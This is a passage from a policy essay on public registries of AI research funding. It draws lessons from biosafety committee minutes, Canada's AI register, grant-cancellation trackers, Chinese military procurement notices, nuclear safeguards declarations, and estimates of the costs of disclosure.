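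*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, Field's 2005 article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reported the results. About 80% of universities replied, but only 45% of biotechnology companies did. Two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing research. Tulane had no minutes to send because its committee had worked by telephone and email. A biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes for two meetings and later admitted writing them from memory for the Sunshine Project.

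The Sunshine Project judged fewer than 5% of the committees "adequate", according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The Sunshine Project was an activist group applying its own standard, so the response rates are better evidence. Those rates are still poor, given that NIH's guidelines already required the minutes.

Hammond asked NIH to cut off funding to more than a dozen universities. By the spring of 2005, NIH had not penalized any of them, though it was investigating every complaint. It had also sent the committees guidance, including *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson 2004). Several universities changed their practices anyway. Tulane and Rockefeller began holding committee meetings in person after the guidance, and Emory's full committee began voting on projects. Requests for records had shown that some committees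 weren't doing the work the records were supposed to describe.

Two years later Hammond tried something close to a registry audit. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told Congress about 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories. The Sunshine Project had compared three years of their committee minutes with public grant databases to see whether each committee had reviewed the federally funded work that seemed to need such a laboratory. Thirty-two institutions had no grants of this kind. The other 68 break down as follows:

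| Relevant grants that appeared in the minutes | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |

The committees may still have done their reviews. Most minutes did not routinely name the organisms under study, so a reader often could not match a review to a grant. But a committee's overseers would have had the same difficulty.

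For *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area in October 2021 for minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings. Six weeks later, none had sent any. Almost five months after the request, only four had sent minutes, and a fifth said its minutes were ready. An NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit the committees because that "isn't really our role as a funder".

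NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) removed the need to request minutes. Institutions must now post the minutes of every meeting held since June 1, 2025, and NIH publishes the committee members' names. By December NIH also required each committee to register the web address of its minutes, according to minutes posted by MRIGlobal (2026), a contract laboratory. Compliance may still be uneven. Mayo Clinic's public page of minutes describes each file as password-protected, though the password might only prevent editing.

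### NIH's August 2026 draft

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace its guidelines with a policy that would cover nearly all laboratory research on human biohazards, including unmodified germs. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would apply to any institution with NIH funding, even for projects that someone else pays for.

NIH (2026) proposes that institutions post every accident report on a public website, including reports of minor accidents that they don't have to send to NIH. Outsiders now have to file a records request to see these reports. Institutions would also have to use standard forms for minutes and accident reports, and get NIH's approval of a written assurance of compliance every four years. One committee member or a small group could approve some lower-risk work without the full committee.

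NIH's draft form for minutes (2026) has a good rule on secrecy. Institutions may black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, but not information that is already widely available, such as researchers' names, the germs they study and grant numbers in public databases. An AI registry could copy this rule almost word for word.

But the form has a field for the institution's own tracking number and none for the grant number, so a reader who repeated Hammond's comparison would still have to match many projects by description. The minutes will also be scattered across the websites of possibly thousands of committees. Adding the grant number and collecting the minutes in one searchable database would probably improve oversight more than several of the proposed changes.

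NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) planned a final policy for the fall of 2026. It would take effect six months after publication.

### What Canada's AI Register shows

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of the AI systems that federal bodies use or are developing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies. The register lists AI systems rather than funded research, but it is a good test of whether a public list lets people challenge what a government does.

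Das and colleagues first counted the answers in fields such as developer, users and stage of development. Then they read the descriptions using an existing framework for studying algorithms in government, which separates the algorithm's decisions, the bureaucratic process around it, and the judgment left to staff. One researcher sorted recurring phrases and claims under these headings, and all four discussed and revised the categories. They also recorded what the entries left out. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretation.

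Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. Contractors and other vendors built 38.1%, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems. About 21% use personal information, but the data used by another 24% is unspecified. Many descriptions include promises of faster work but nothing about errors, and few include how employees learn to use a system or when they may overrule it.

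A tool for employees can still affect the public. For example, border officers use a system called Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travelers. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check a flag. A traveler who suspects that the system caused a delay could learn that it exists, but not how to dispute the result. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". They also could not find Chinook, a widely criticized tool for processing visa applications, in the register, although it might appear under another name.

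The government presented the register partly as a way to reduce duplication and help departments work more efficiently. It may be doing that quite well, since a department that wants a chatbot can see that several others have adapted one called CANChat. Das and colleagues did not ask officials whether they use the register this way, or check whether anyone had tried to use it to challenge a decision. But the government also promoted the register as a form of transparency, and a list of tools doesn't give citizens much power over the people who use them.

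Even with complete entries, an AI funding registry could leave readers with no way to get a response from the funding agency. Each entry should therefore link to a procedure for raising a concern, and the agency should have to publish a reply within a fixed time, such as 60 days. The agency could still reject the complaint, but it would have to give its reasons publicly.

### Volunteers who tracked canceled grants

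The most active recent users of award data wanted to hold funders to account for stopping research. In early 2025 the Trump administration began cancelling large numbers of research grants, many on subjects such as gender, diversity and vaccine hesitancy. The official lists of cancellations were incomplete, so Noam Ross, a data scientist, and Scott Delaney, an epidemiologist, started Grant Watch, later renamed Grant Witness, to build a better one.

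The volunteers combined official lists with changes in federal award databases and reports from scientists who had lost their grants. They used award numbers to match each cancellation to a public entry with the title, institution and amount. The databases generally did not include the reason a grant had ended, so the volunteers needed the termination letters that researchers had received.

Reporters used the list to show how far the cuts extended, which would have been much harder without it. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that many of NIH's terminations were illegal, and the agency restored hundreds of grants. The Supreme Court decided in August that claims over the canceled grants probably belonged in a different court. The volunteers do not deserve credit for the Boston ruling, because the plaintiffs had their own letters and obtained internal government documents.

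The volunteers depended on records that agencies had created years earlier for other reasons. An AI registry should support the same kind of work by keeping records of canceled projects, with the date and stated reason for each. The registry would help critics of every kind, including the activists and officials who search award lists for grants to attack.

### Who would act on an AI registry

Legislators have the most power, because they can cut an agency's budget or attach conditions to it. Committees can also subpoena documents, but usually only if the chair or the majority agrees. Members of the minority party can question the agency in public, which may embarrass it into answering. Legislators' main difficulty is understanding the registry entries, since few of them or their staff could tell a worrying AI project from an ordinary one.

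Auditors can read the files behind an entry. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general recommended that NIH consider referring the Wuhan institute for debarment, and HHS had debarred it by September. But auditors can't force an agency to accept their advice, as GAO found when it asked HHS to publish more about its pathogen reviews. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump dismissed the one at HHS and more than a dozen others in January 2025. GAO has more protection because it works for Congress.

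Journalists have no formal power over an agency, but they can request records, sue for them and make a problem embarrassing enough for legislators to notice. This takes money and patience, and a registry would reduce the cost by showing reporters which documents to request, as the RePORTER entry did for EcoHealth.

Scientists are the readers most likely to understand an entry. An AI researcher might notice that a project's planned tests could not detect the danger its funder had identified. But the researcher may need a grant from the same funder next year, and criticizing a colleague's project is also risky. Legislators and auditors should therefore be able to hire experts who don't depend on the funder, and scientists should be able to submit concerns without having their names published.

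Rival agencies know the subject, often have the necessary clearances, and may be glad to criticize a competitor. If NSF funded software that could attack power plants, the Energy Department could object through the White House, and the president's budget office could slow the spending. But an agency might exaggerate a risk to win control of a program. It can also lose the argument, as happened to the State Department official who objected to the CIA's model of a germ bomb.

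Scientists, reporters, auditors and committees are each unlikely to hold a funder to account alone. Suppose an entry shows that the developers of an AI hacking tool are six months late with their safety tests. A scientist could explain why the delay matters, and a reporter could publicize it. An auditor could then find out what went wrong, and a committee could withhold next year's funding until the tests were complete. The registry would have to publish the due date for the scientist to notice the delay.

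### A current test without a registry

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The framework involves testing private models rather than funding research, but outsiders have similar reasons to want the details. They might ask what the tests measure, who sees the results, and what result would lead officials to press for a delay.

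By early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without that information, scientists can't evaluate the tests, and legislators can't easily tell whether officials treat every company alike.

Some of the other oversight powers remain. Reporters can sue for the records, although several generations of models could be released before a lawsuit ends. A congressional committee could ask GAO for an audit or issue a subpoena if its majority were willing to confront the White House. Participating companies know some of the details, but they have good reason not to annoy the officials who examine their products.

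If a committee or a court obtains the testing criteria within a few months, that would be decent evidence that existing powers can work without a disclosure law. If the criteria are still secret after another year of model releases, the case for a law with specific publication duties will be much stronger.

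## Using the records to detect risky programs

Legislators and reporters can hold a funder to account only for programs they know about. They may miss a risky program because nobody who understands the danger has read its entry, because the entry is misleading, or because the funder never listed it. A registry helps most with programs listed openly, since readers only have to search it well. Readers can detect a misleading description if the entry contains enough facts to check against each other and against outside records. They can't find an omitted program in the registry, but the registry can help them interpret other evidence about it.

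### Chinese military projects in public notices

The Chinese military advertises many of its purchases online, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have used these notices to find AI projects that had received little attention abroad.

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study for CSET, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven uses and, according to CSET, had an AI research assistant check the sorting. The military seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predicting equipment failures, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. About 1.9% of the public contracts it awarded between April and November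 2020 were for AI. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers were on US export control or sanctions lists.

The 2025 study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, covered notices from 2023 and 2024. The CSET team first searched for possible AI contracts with a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "swarm", "target recognition" and "algorithm". They then classified each notice twice, by applying further keywords to its title and by giving a language model a written definition of AI-related work. The team accepted the answer if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. This produced 2,857 award notices with 1,560 different winners, and the team researched the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

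Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. The results for universities are probably more useful to outsiders. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work helps the military. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 14 had a medium or low rating and eight had no rating. East China Normal University, rated low, had won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was unrated, had a contract for a prototype that lets swarms navigate together. A foreign university considering a partnership with either could have found information in the notices that was missing from the ratings.

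The 2,857 notices are not a count of dangerous projects, because CSET included virtual reality, data labeling and anything else that "may involve" AI, and most of the contracts were small. The notices also seem to leave out most of the spending. The 2,090 that listed a value total $535.5 million over two years, whereas the 2021 study estimated that the military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. This comparison is rough because the studies used different methods and covered different years. Both datasets exclude classified contracts, and the later one also lacks a set of contracts from early 2023.

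A registry could make this kind of search much easier. CSET needed two keyword lists, a language model and human readers to decide which contracts involved AI. The team then had to trace subsidiaries to their parent organizations, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. A registry that recorded the type of AI and the parent organization would provide this information, although someone would still have to notice which entries mattered. Even then, detection might not lead to action. In 2025 the vast majority of the private companies and research institutions in the data were still not under US sanctions.

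### Losing access to the records

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests are more revealing than award notices because they describe what the military wants in more detail. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, or to generate deepfakes.

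Probasco and colleagues quote from these requests without citing individual documents, because the documents are no longer online and the material is sensitive. Readers therefore have to trust the translations and the choice of examples. They could have checked both in a public registry with a permanent archive.

The Chinese government has become more worried about this kind of research. Brussee's *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026) reports that in 2022 China's cabinet called on officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation". This means combining many individually harmless records into a revealing picture, as CSET did. Foreign users lost access to a major company database and an academic database in 2022 and 2023. Morris's *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026) describes rules from February 2025 that ban people from publishing undisclosed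 military information online, including details of weapons development. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* found that restrictions seemed to be growing fastest in technology policy.

Some records are still available. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province. The unit wanted a cyber operations training system that worked with DeepSeek's models and was capable of "intelligent attack". C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, analyzed Chinese contracts from as late as January 2026. Outsiders can evidently still find military AI projects this way, but they can't count on the records staying online. A government that publishes to attract more bidders can stop when it decides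 that foreign readers benefit too much, while a legal duty to publish is harder to drop quietly.

### Checking a misleading description

Some of the Chinese notices disclose a contract while hiding its subject. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the military, won almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". That title could describe anything from a weather model to a missile guidance system.

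Other records list important purchases under contracts for something else. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth about $354,000. The deliverables included four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China. Anyone sorting contracts by title would have put this one under buildings. The purchase may be innocent, since new offices need computers, and the records don't show whether export-controlled equipment ever reached the military. But a separate field for computing equipment would at least let readers find the purchase and ask about it.

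An institution can also mislead by describing itself selectively. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The buyers used their academic status to justify the imports and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies. If the chips were about as fast as the rented ones in the earlier cost estimates, together they could do around 7 × 10²³ operations in a year, which is enough to train a large biological model but far too little for a frontier model.

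A registry can make it harder to disguise a risky project by asking for several facts that should fit together. Suppose an entry describes a project as weather forecasting and lists a plausible amount of computing power, but the partner is a company that sells hacking tools, and the university is advertising for people who can analyze malware. Each of these facts might have a harmless explanation, but together they justify a phone call to the funder. To avoid suspicion, the university would have to invent a partner and keep its job advertisements consistent with that story for years, and a former employee could still contradict it. Disguising the project would be much easier if the registry asked only for a title and an abstract.

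### A program that declarations did not reveal

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and medicines. The full program employed tens of thousands of people. From 1987 the Soviet government filed yearly declarations under the convention, but they did not reveal the program.

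Outsiders had some evidence. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw equipment hard to reconcile with vaccine work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and supplied more detail. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

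A public registry would probably not have exposed the program sooner. Biopreparat did make some civilian products, so its managers could have declared real but unimportant projects. The declarations might have helped once Pasechnik had talked, because governments could then have compared them with a detailed account from someone who had run one of the institutes. But it took about fifteen years for such a person to come forward, and nobody could have planned on it. The secret American projects of 2001 also came to light through people, in that case reporters, rather than through a comparison of forms.

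### Learning from missing records

An unexplained gap in published research can sometimes reveal a secret program. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the American physicists who had published frequently on nuclear fission had almost stopped. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

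Flyorov was right that American physicists were holding back papers on fission, as they had agreed to do in 1940, and that a bomb project was under way. It is less clear how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941.

His inference depended on knowing what normal publication looked like. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and dozens of papers about it had appeared in 1939. One plausible innocent explanation was that many American physicists had left their usual work to develop radar, but that would not easily explain why nearly everyone in the field had stopped publishing.

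A registry would provide a similar baseline for AI researchers' funding. Suppose a professor has won an award for automated hacking research every two years for a decade, and then the awards stop. The professor still has a university post and a growing group of students, but no listed funding. A classified sponsor would explain this, but so would a private donor or a company contract. A lack of public information from AI companies is much weaker evidence, because they often keep research secret for commercial reasons.

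Missing web pages are also weak evidence of secrecy. Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad, but only about 10% of the total showed clear signs of deliberate blocking. Most of the other failures seemed to come from slow or fragmented networks. An analyst who treated every dead link as a sign of a secret program would be wrong most of the time. A registry can reduce this problem by recording why an entry disappeared.

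### How much an odd record should change a reader's mind

Bayes's rule is a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. The updated probability that a risky program exists depends on how likely it seemed beforehand and on how much more often the evidence appears when such a program exists than when none does.

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a certain laboratory is hiding a risky AI program. They compare its registry entries with its electricity bills and look for an odd record, meaning that the laboratory uses much more power than its listed projects need. They estimate a 30% chance of finding one if there is a hidden program, and a 5% chance if there isn't, perhaps because of an inefficient cooling system. These numbers are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow with 1,000 such laboratories:

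| | Odd record | No odd record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden program | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No hidden program | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of the 75 laboratories with odd records, 30 have a hidden program, so an odd record raises the chance of a hidden program from 10% to 40%. That is a good reason to investigate but not to punish anyone. Of the 925 laboratories with clean records, 70 have a hidden program, so a clean record lowers the chance only to about 8%. A clean record is hardly reassuring, because 70% of the hidden programs leave no odd record.

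The starting probability matters as much here as it did in the screening of AI awards. If only 1% of laboratories had a hidden program, an odd record would raise the chance to just 6%. If the laboratory in the original example had also bought chips that match no listed project, and this evidence was just as informative, the chance would rise from 40% to 80%. This assumes the two clues are independent. If one new cooling system explains both the extra power and the unexpected equipment order, the second clue adds very little.

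People who run secret programs can also adapt. If they learned which comparisons analysts make and reduced their chance of leaving an odd record from 30% to 10%, finding one would raise the probability of a secret program to only about 18%. Analysts should therefore publish the fields that laboratories have to fill in, but not every test they run on the answers.

### Declaring research to nuclear inspectors

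Nuclear inspectors have dealt with hidden programs for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't using their nuclear material to build them. In practice, it used to inspect mainly facilities that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run an extensive weapons program that yearly inspections of its declared sites had almost entirely missed (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*).

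The response was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires participating countries to declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium, making fuel, running reactors and reprocessing spent fuel.

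Suppose a government laboratory is developing a centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the kind needed for reactor fuel or a bomb. The engineers test it empty, so inspectors have no uranium to measure. The government must still describe the research in general terms and give its location. It must update the declaration by May 15 each year or state that nothing has changed. It must also declare its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. For private research with no government involvement, it must make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of waste. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt.

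The declarations go to the IAEA in confidence, and inspectors can compare them with other evidence. Exporting countries report sales of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm a sale. If the laboratory's declaration mentions a small research project but the country has imported parts for hundreds of centrifuges, the agency normally gives the government a chance to explain the discrepancy. It can then ask to visit the laboratory with 24 hours' notice, look around, examine records and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. These visits are selective because the agency is not allowed to check every declaration "mechanistically or systematically".

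Governments also have to find the research before they can declare it. *Nuclear Fuel Cycle-Related Research and Development Under the Additional Protocol* (Robertson, Bayer and Graham, 2023) describes how Australia's safeguards office does this. Staff search for relevant publications and patents every year, track each institution's output in a spreadsheet, and ask researchers specific questions. This is harder because researchers and regulators use different words for the same work. The searches also let staff warn researchers about permits they may need later. An AI registry office could use almost the same method to find researchers who don't report their work because they have never heard of the registry.

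### What the nuclear system adds to a public list

A public list depends on a volunteer noticing a problem and persuading someone else to investigate. The nuclear system has paid staff whose job is to notice problems, and they have a right to ask questions and visit. Its confidentiality probably also makes governments willing to declare more. But outsiders can't check the inspectors' work, so an oversight system for AI would need both a public tier and an inspectors' tier.

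Even inspectors with these powers often can't rule out a hidden program. The IAEA's report for 2024 covered 137 countries with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of them, the agency drew the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could confirm peaceful use only for the material that governments had declared. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives similar figures for the following year, with 75 countries receiving the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. A country without the broader conclusion isn't necessarily hiding anything. Ukraine didn't receive it because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of its material. In Iran, the agency couldn't verify previously declared highly enriched uranium because the government would not cooperate.

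AI has no equivalent treaty, no international inspectors and no agreed list of research to declare. The nuclear system would be difficult to copy even if governments wanted to. Enriching uranium takes special equipment and can leave particles that a laboratory can detect on a cloth. Training an AI system to attack power plants takes the same chips as training one to answer customer complaints, and the developer can copy the result to another country in minutes. An inspector visiting a data center could count the chips but would need its computer records to find out what they were doing.

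The exemption for basic research would also cause more trouble in AI than in nuclear research. A nuclear physicist's theory is usually years of engineering away from a weapon, whereas a developer may use a new training method within weeks of reading about it. Governments might insist on exemptions for themselves. Britain's protocol covers only research done for, with or otherwise relevant to a country without nuclear weapons, according to text published by the UK government. The United States and China could ask for similar terms in an AI agreement, which would leave out much of the research that other countries most want to know about.

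### Other ways to find a risky program

Computing and data centers are the closest thing AI has to uranium. At the chip speed used in the earlier cost estimates, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 290 days. A building with that many chips is hard to hide because it needs a large power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Tracking computing is therefore a better way to find a big undeclared program than searching funding records. But 64 chips, which would fit in an ordinary university server room, could adapt an open model to a dangerous task in a week, using about 1.5 × 10²² operations. An award record might well be the only public trace of a project that size.

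Reports of dangerous capabilities come closer to what a reviewer wants to know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and colleagues, proposed that developers and outside researchers report any dangerous ability they discover in an AI model to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the warning to the agencies best placed to prepare a defense, much as security researchers report software flaws to companies before publishing them. The proposal predates the repeal of Biden's reporting order, and Congress has not made such a system mandatory since. The system would also depend on somebody testing the model for the right ability. Funding records are available earlier, and the coordinator could use them to choose which projects to test.

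Whistleblowers can reveal programs that leave no useful public record, as Pasechnik did. They know what a project is for, which is the hardest thing to learn by tracking money or chips. But few people are willing to risk losing a career or going to prison, and those who are may see only part of a program. A registry could make it easier to come forward. An engineer who suspects that a project is improper could look it up and find that the university had described it as weather research, or had never reported it. The engineer would then have a specific complaint that an auditor could check in an afternoon.

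Two AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

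For research inside those two companies, embedded evaluators are probably more useful than any funding record. They can examine a model before its release, ask the people who trained it what they were trying to do, and notice when an internal project changes direction. But each company chose its evaluators and agreed to the terms, and could presumably end the arrangement. The agreements also don't give the evaluators access to national laboratories or military contractors. A government could do something similar for the research it funds by requiring recipients of the largest or riskiest awards to admit evaluators. It would need a registry, or at least a complete internal list, to decide where to send them.

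Evaluators would also help detect abilities that nobody planned. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had built an AI system to design new drugs, partly with NIH grants. The system normally penalized molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a security conference, the company's researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The researchers did not make any of the molecules, which would have been a separate and difficult task.

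An honest registry entry for those grants would have described a project to find safer medicines. Checking the entry against purchases, staff or computing would have revealed no deception, because the entry would have been accurate. Reviewers could have found the danger only by asking what else the system could do, which the researchers themselves had not considered until the conference organizers invited them to.

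## Estimating the costs and harms of disclosure

Asking every AI researcher what else their system could be used for takes time, and publishing the answers could help people who want to misuse it. Critics also worry that disclosure would expose scientists to political attacks, scare off companies, push risky work into secrecy and provoke rival countries. Some of these problems are much better documented than others.

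### Hours and dollars

American academics already spend a lot of time on forms. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce this work, surveys researchers about it every few years. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that in the latest survey, from 2018, researchers spent 44.3% of their research time on requirements, or about 12 hours a week, up from 42.3% in the two earlier surveys. More than 11,000 people took part (Licitra, *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*). The figures are researchers' own estimates and include time spent writing proposals, which almost any system would require.

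Suppose an AI registry covers 10,000 awards a year, and each entry takes four hours of work at $75 an hour. The registry would take 40,000 hours a year and cost $3 million, which is less than 0.1% of federal spending on AI research. For a researcher with one award, four hours is less than 1% of the time they already spend meeting requirements each year.

Full risk assessments would cost more. If each takes 80 hours, the total depends heavily on how many projects need one:

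| Awards with a full assessment | Extra hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $3.0 million |
| 50 (0.5%) | 4,000 | $3.3 million |
| 200 (2%) | 16,000 | $4.2 million |
| 1,000 (10%) | 80,000 | $9.0 million |

Eighty hours is a guess and could be far too low. For a federal rule on studies that deliberately expose people to substances such as pesticides, the official estimate is 6,117 hours a year for three respondents, at about $119 an hour. Research on human volunteers needs unusually careful paperwork, so this is probably an upper limit. If each assessment took as many hours as one of those respondents spends in a year, 200 assessments would cost about $49 million.

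The $3 million also leaves out the work that universities do around a form, such as training staff and checking answers. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) gives figures for research security disclosures, in which scientists report their foreign ties and funding. The 116 institutions that receive more than $100 million a year in federal research money estimated that they each spent an average of $444,008 on these disclosures in one year. The total was $51.5 million, 17 times the cost of the hypothetical AI entries. Institutions that want less regulation may overestimate their costs, and the rule covers every field of science, but the comparison suggests that the form itself could be the cheapest part of disclosure.

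Smaller institutions spent less, $100,202 on average, but probably more per research dollar. For a college with $10 million in federal research money, $100,202 would be 1%, while for a university with $200 million, $444,008 would be about 0.2%.

A registry would be affordable on its own, but it would add to many earlier requirements, most of which were affordable too. Licitra reports that the burden comes from many requirements at many agencies rather than from a few terrible ones. According to the National Academies, 62% of the research rules the government has adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. A funder that adds a registry form should therefore remove another form that collects similar information. It should fill in what it already knows and request a full assessment only for projects it wants to fund. After a year or two, it could delete any field that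 readers never use.

### What a list of risky projects gives away

A thief could use a registry to find out which laboratory has a model worth stealing. A rival state could learn which ideas American experts consider promising. Just learning that specialists consider something both dangerous and possible could be enough to interest would-be imitators. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make.

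Turning that interest into a weapon required more detailed information. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a RAND working paper, describes how Zawahiri's anthrax program copied methods from scientific journals. Al-Qaeda built a crude high-containment laboratory and began growing the bacteria, but it never carried out the planned attack. A list of grants would have contained the warning but not the methods that the program copied from journals.

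RAND's framework guides decisions about whether to publish research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before submitting a proposal, researchers state whether the project is likely to produce hazardous information. If not, they can skip most of the form. They reassess the project after it starts and again at the end. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use a grid to combine the scores into a risk category. Low-risk projects go ahead normally, riskier ones may have to leave out methods or data, and in rare cases a project stops altogether. RAND tried the questions on its own projects and in a tabletop exercise, which is a reasonable test of whether people can use them but not of whether the scores are right.

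The same scales could help reviewers decide what to include in a public registry entry. For the invented project on water treatment software, they might rate the statement that the system writes test attacks 2 for probability and 1 for impact, since security researchers already know this is possible. They might rate the location of the computers 3 for probability and 4 for impact, and the details of an unrepaired flaw 4 and 5. Only the statement about test attacks belongs in the public entry.

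Scoring items one at a time can miss what a reader learns from the whole list. The abstracts of most civilian grants are already public, and Sharma and colleagues found dual-use material in the open titles and abstracts of biology papers. A registry would add an official dual-use mark to perhaps 50 of 10,000 awards. A foreign intelligence service could do most of that sorting itself, because a language model can read 10,000 abstracts cheaply in a few hours. The mark would save amateurs more time, but they are also the least able to use what they find.

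Official marks reveal the most when the abstract is vague. The government's reviewers have read the full proposal, so if they mark a project that sounds harmless, a rival learns that the proposal contains something interesting. Cleared reviewers should look for such cases before publication. For a few projects, they could show the mark only to legislators until the laboratory has passed a security check. The public entry would still give the funder, the amount and the general purpose.

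### How a public award list became a target list

In October 2024 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Senator Ted Cruz, published a report on National Science Foundation grants that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. They started with the grant descriptions on USAspending and narrowed them down mostly with keywords:

| Step | Grants left |
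|---|---|
| All NSF grants in the period, January 2021 to April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Keep those with at least one keyword or phrase | 29,099 |
| Remove those with only one | 25,981 |
| Keep those that a spreadsheet formula identified as DEI | 12,295 |
| Again remove those with only one keyword or phrase | 6,580 |
| Remove scientific uses of words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Read 1,461 grants individually and remove 31 | 3,483 |

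The keyword list was so broad that about 90% of all NSF grants passed the first filter. The final list contained $2.05 billion in grants, more than 2,000 of which no staff member reviewed individually.

After the committee released the full database in February 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reviewed 100 random abstracts from it and found that 40 fitted the committee's label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. This was one person's judgment, and with a sample of 100 the share of clear mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Even 30% would be more than 1,000 grants. The committee's staff had removed only 2% of the grants they read. They read all the largest ones, which may have fitted the label better, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

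ProPublica found similar mistakes. A study of how mint plants evolved was on the list, apparently because its description contained "diversify" and "female". It seems a device to treat severe bleeding was included because of the words "victims" and "trauma".

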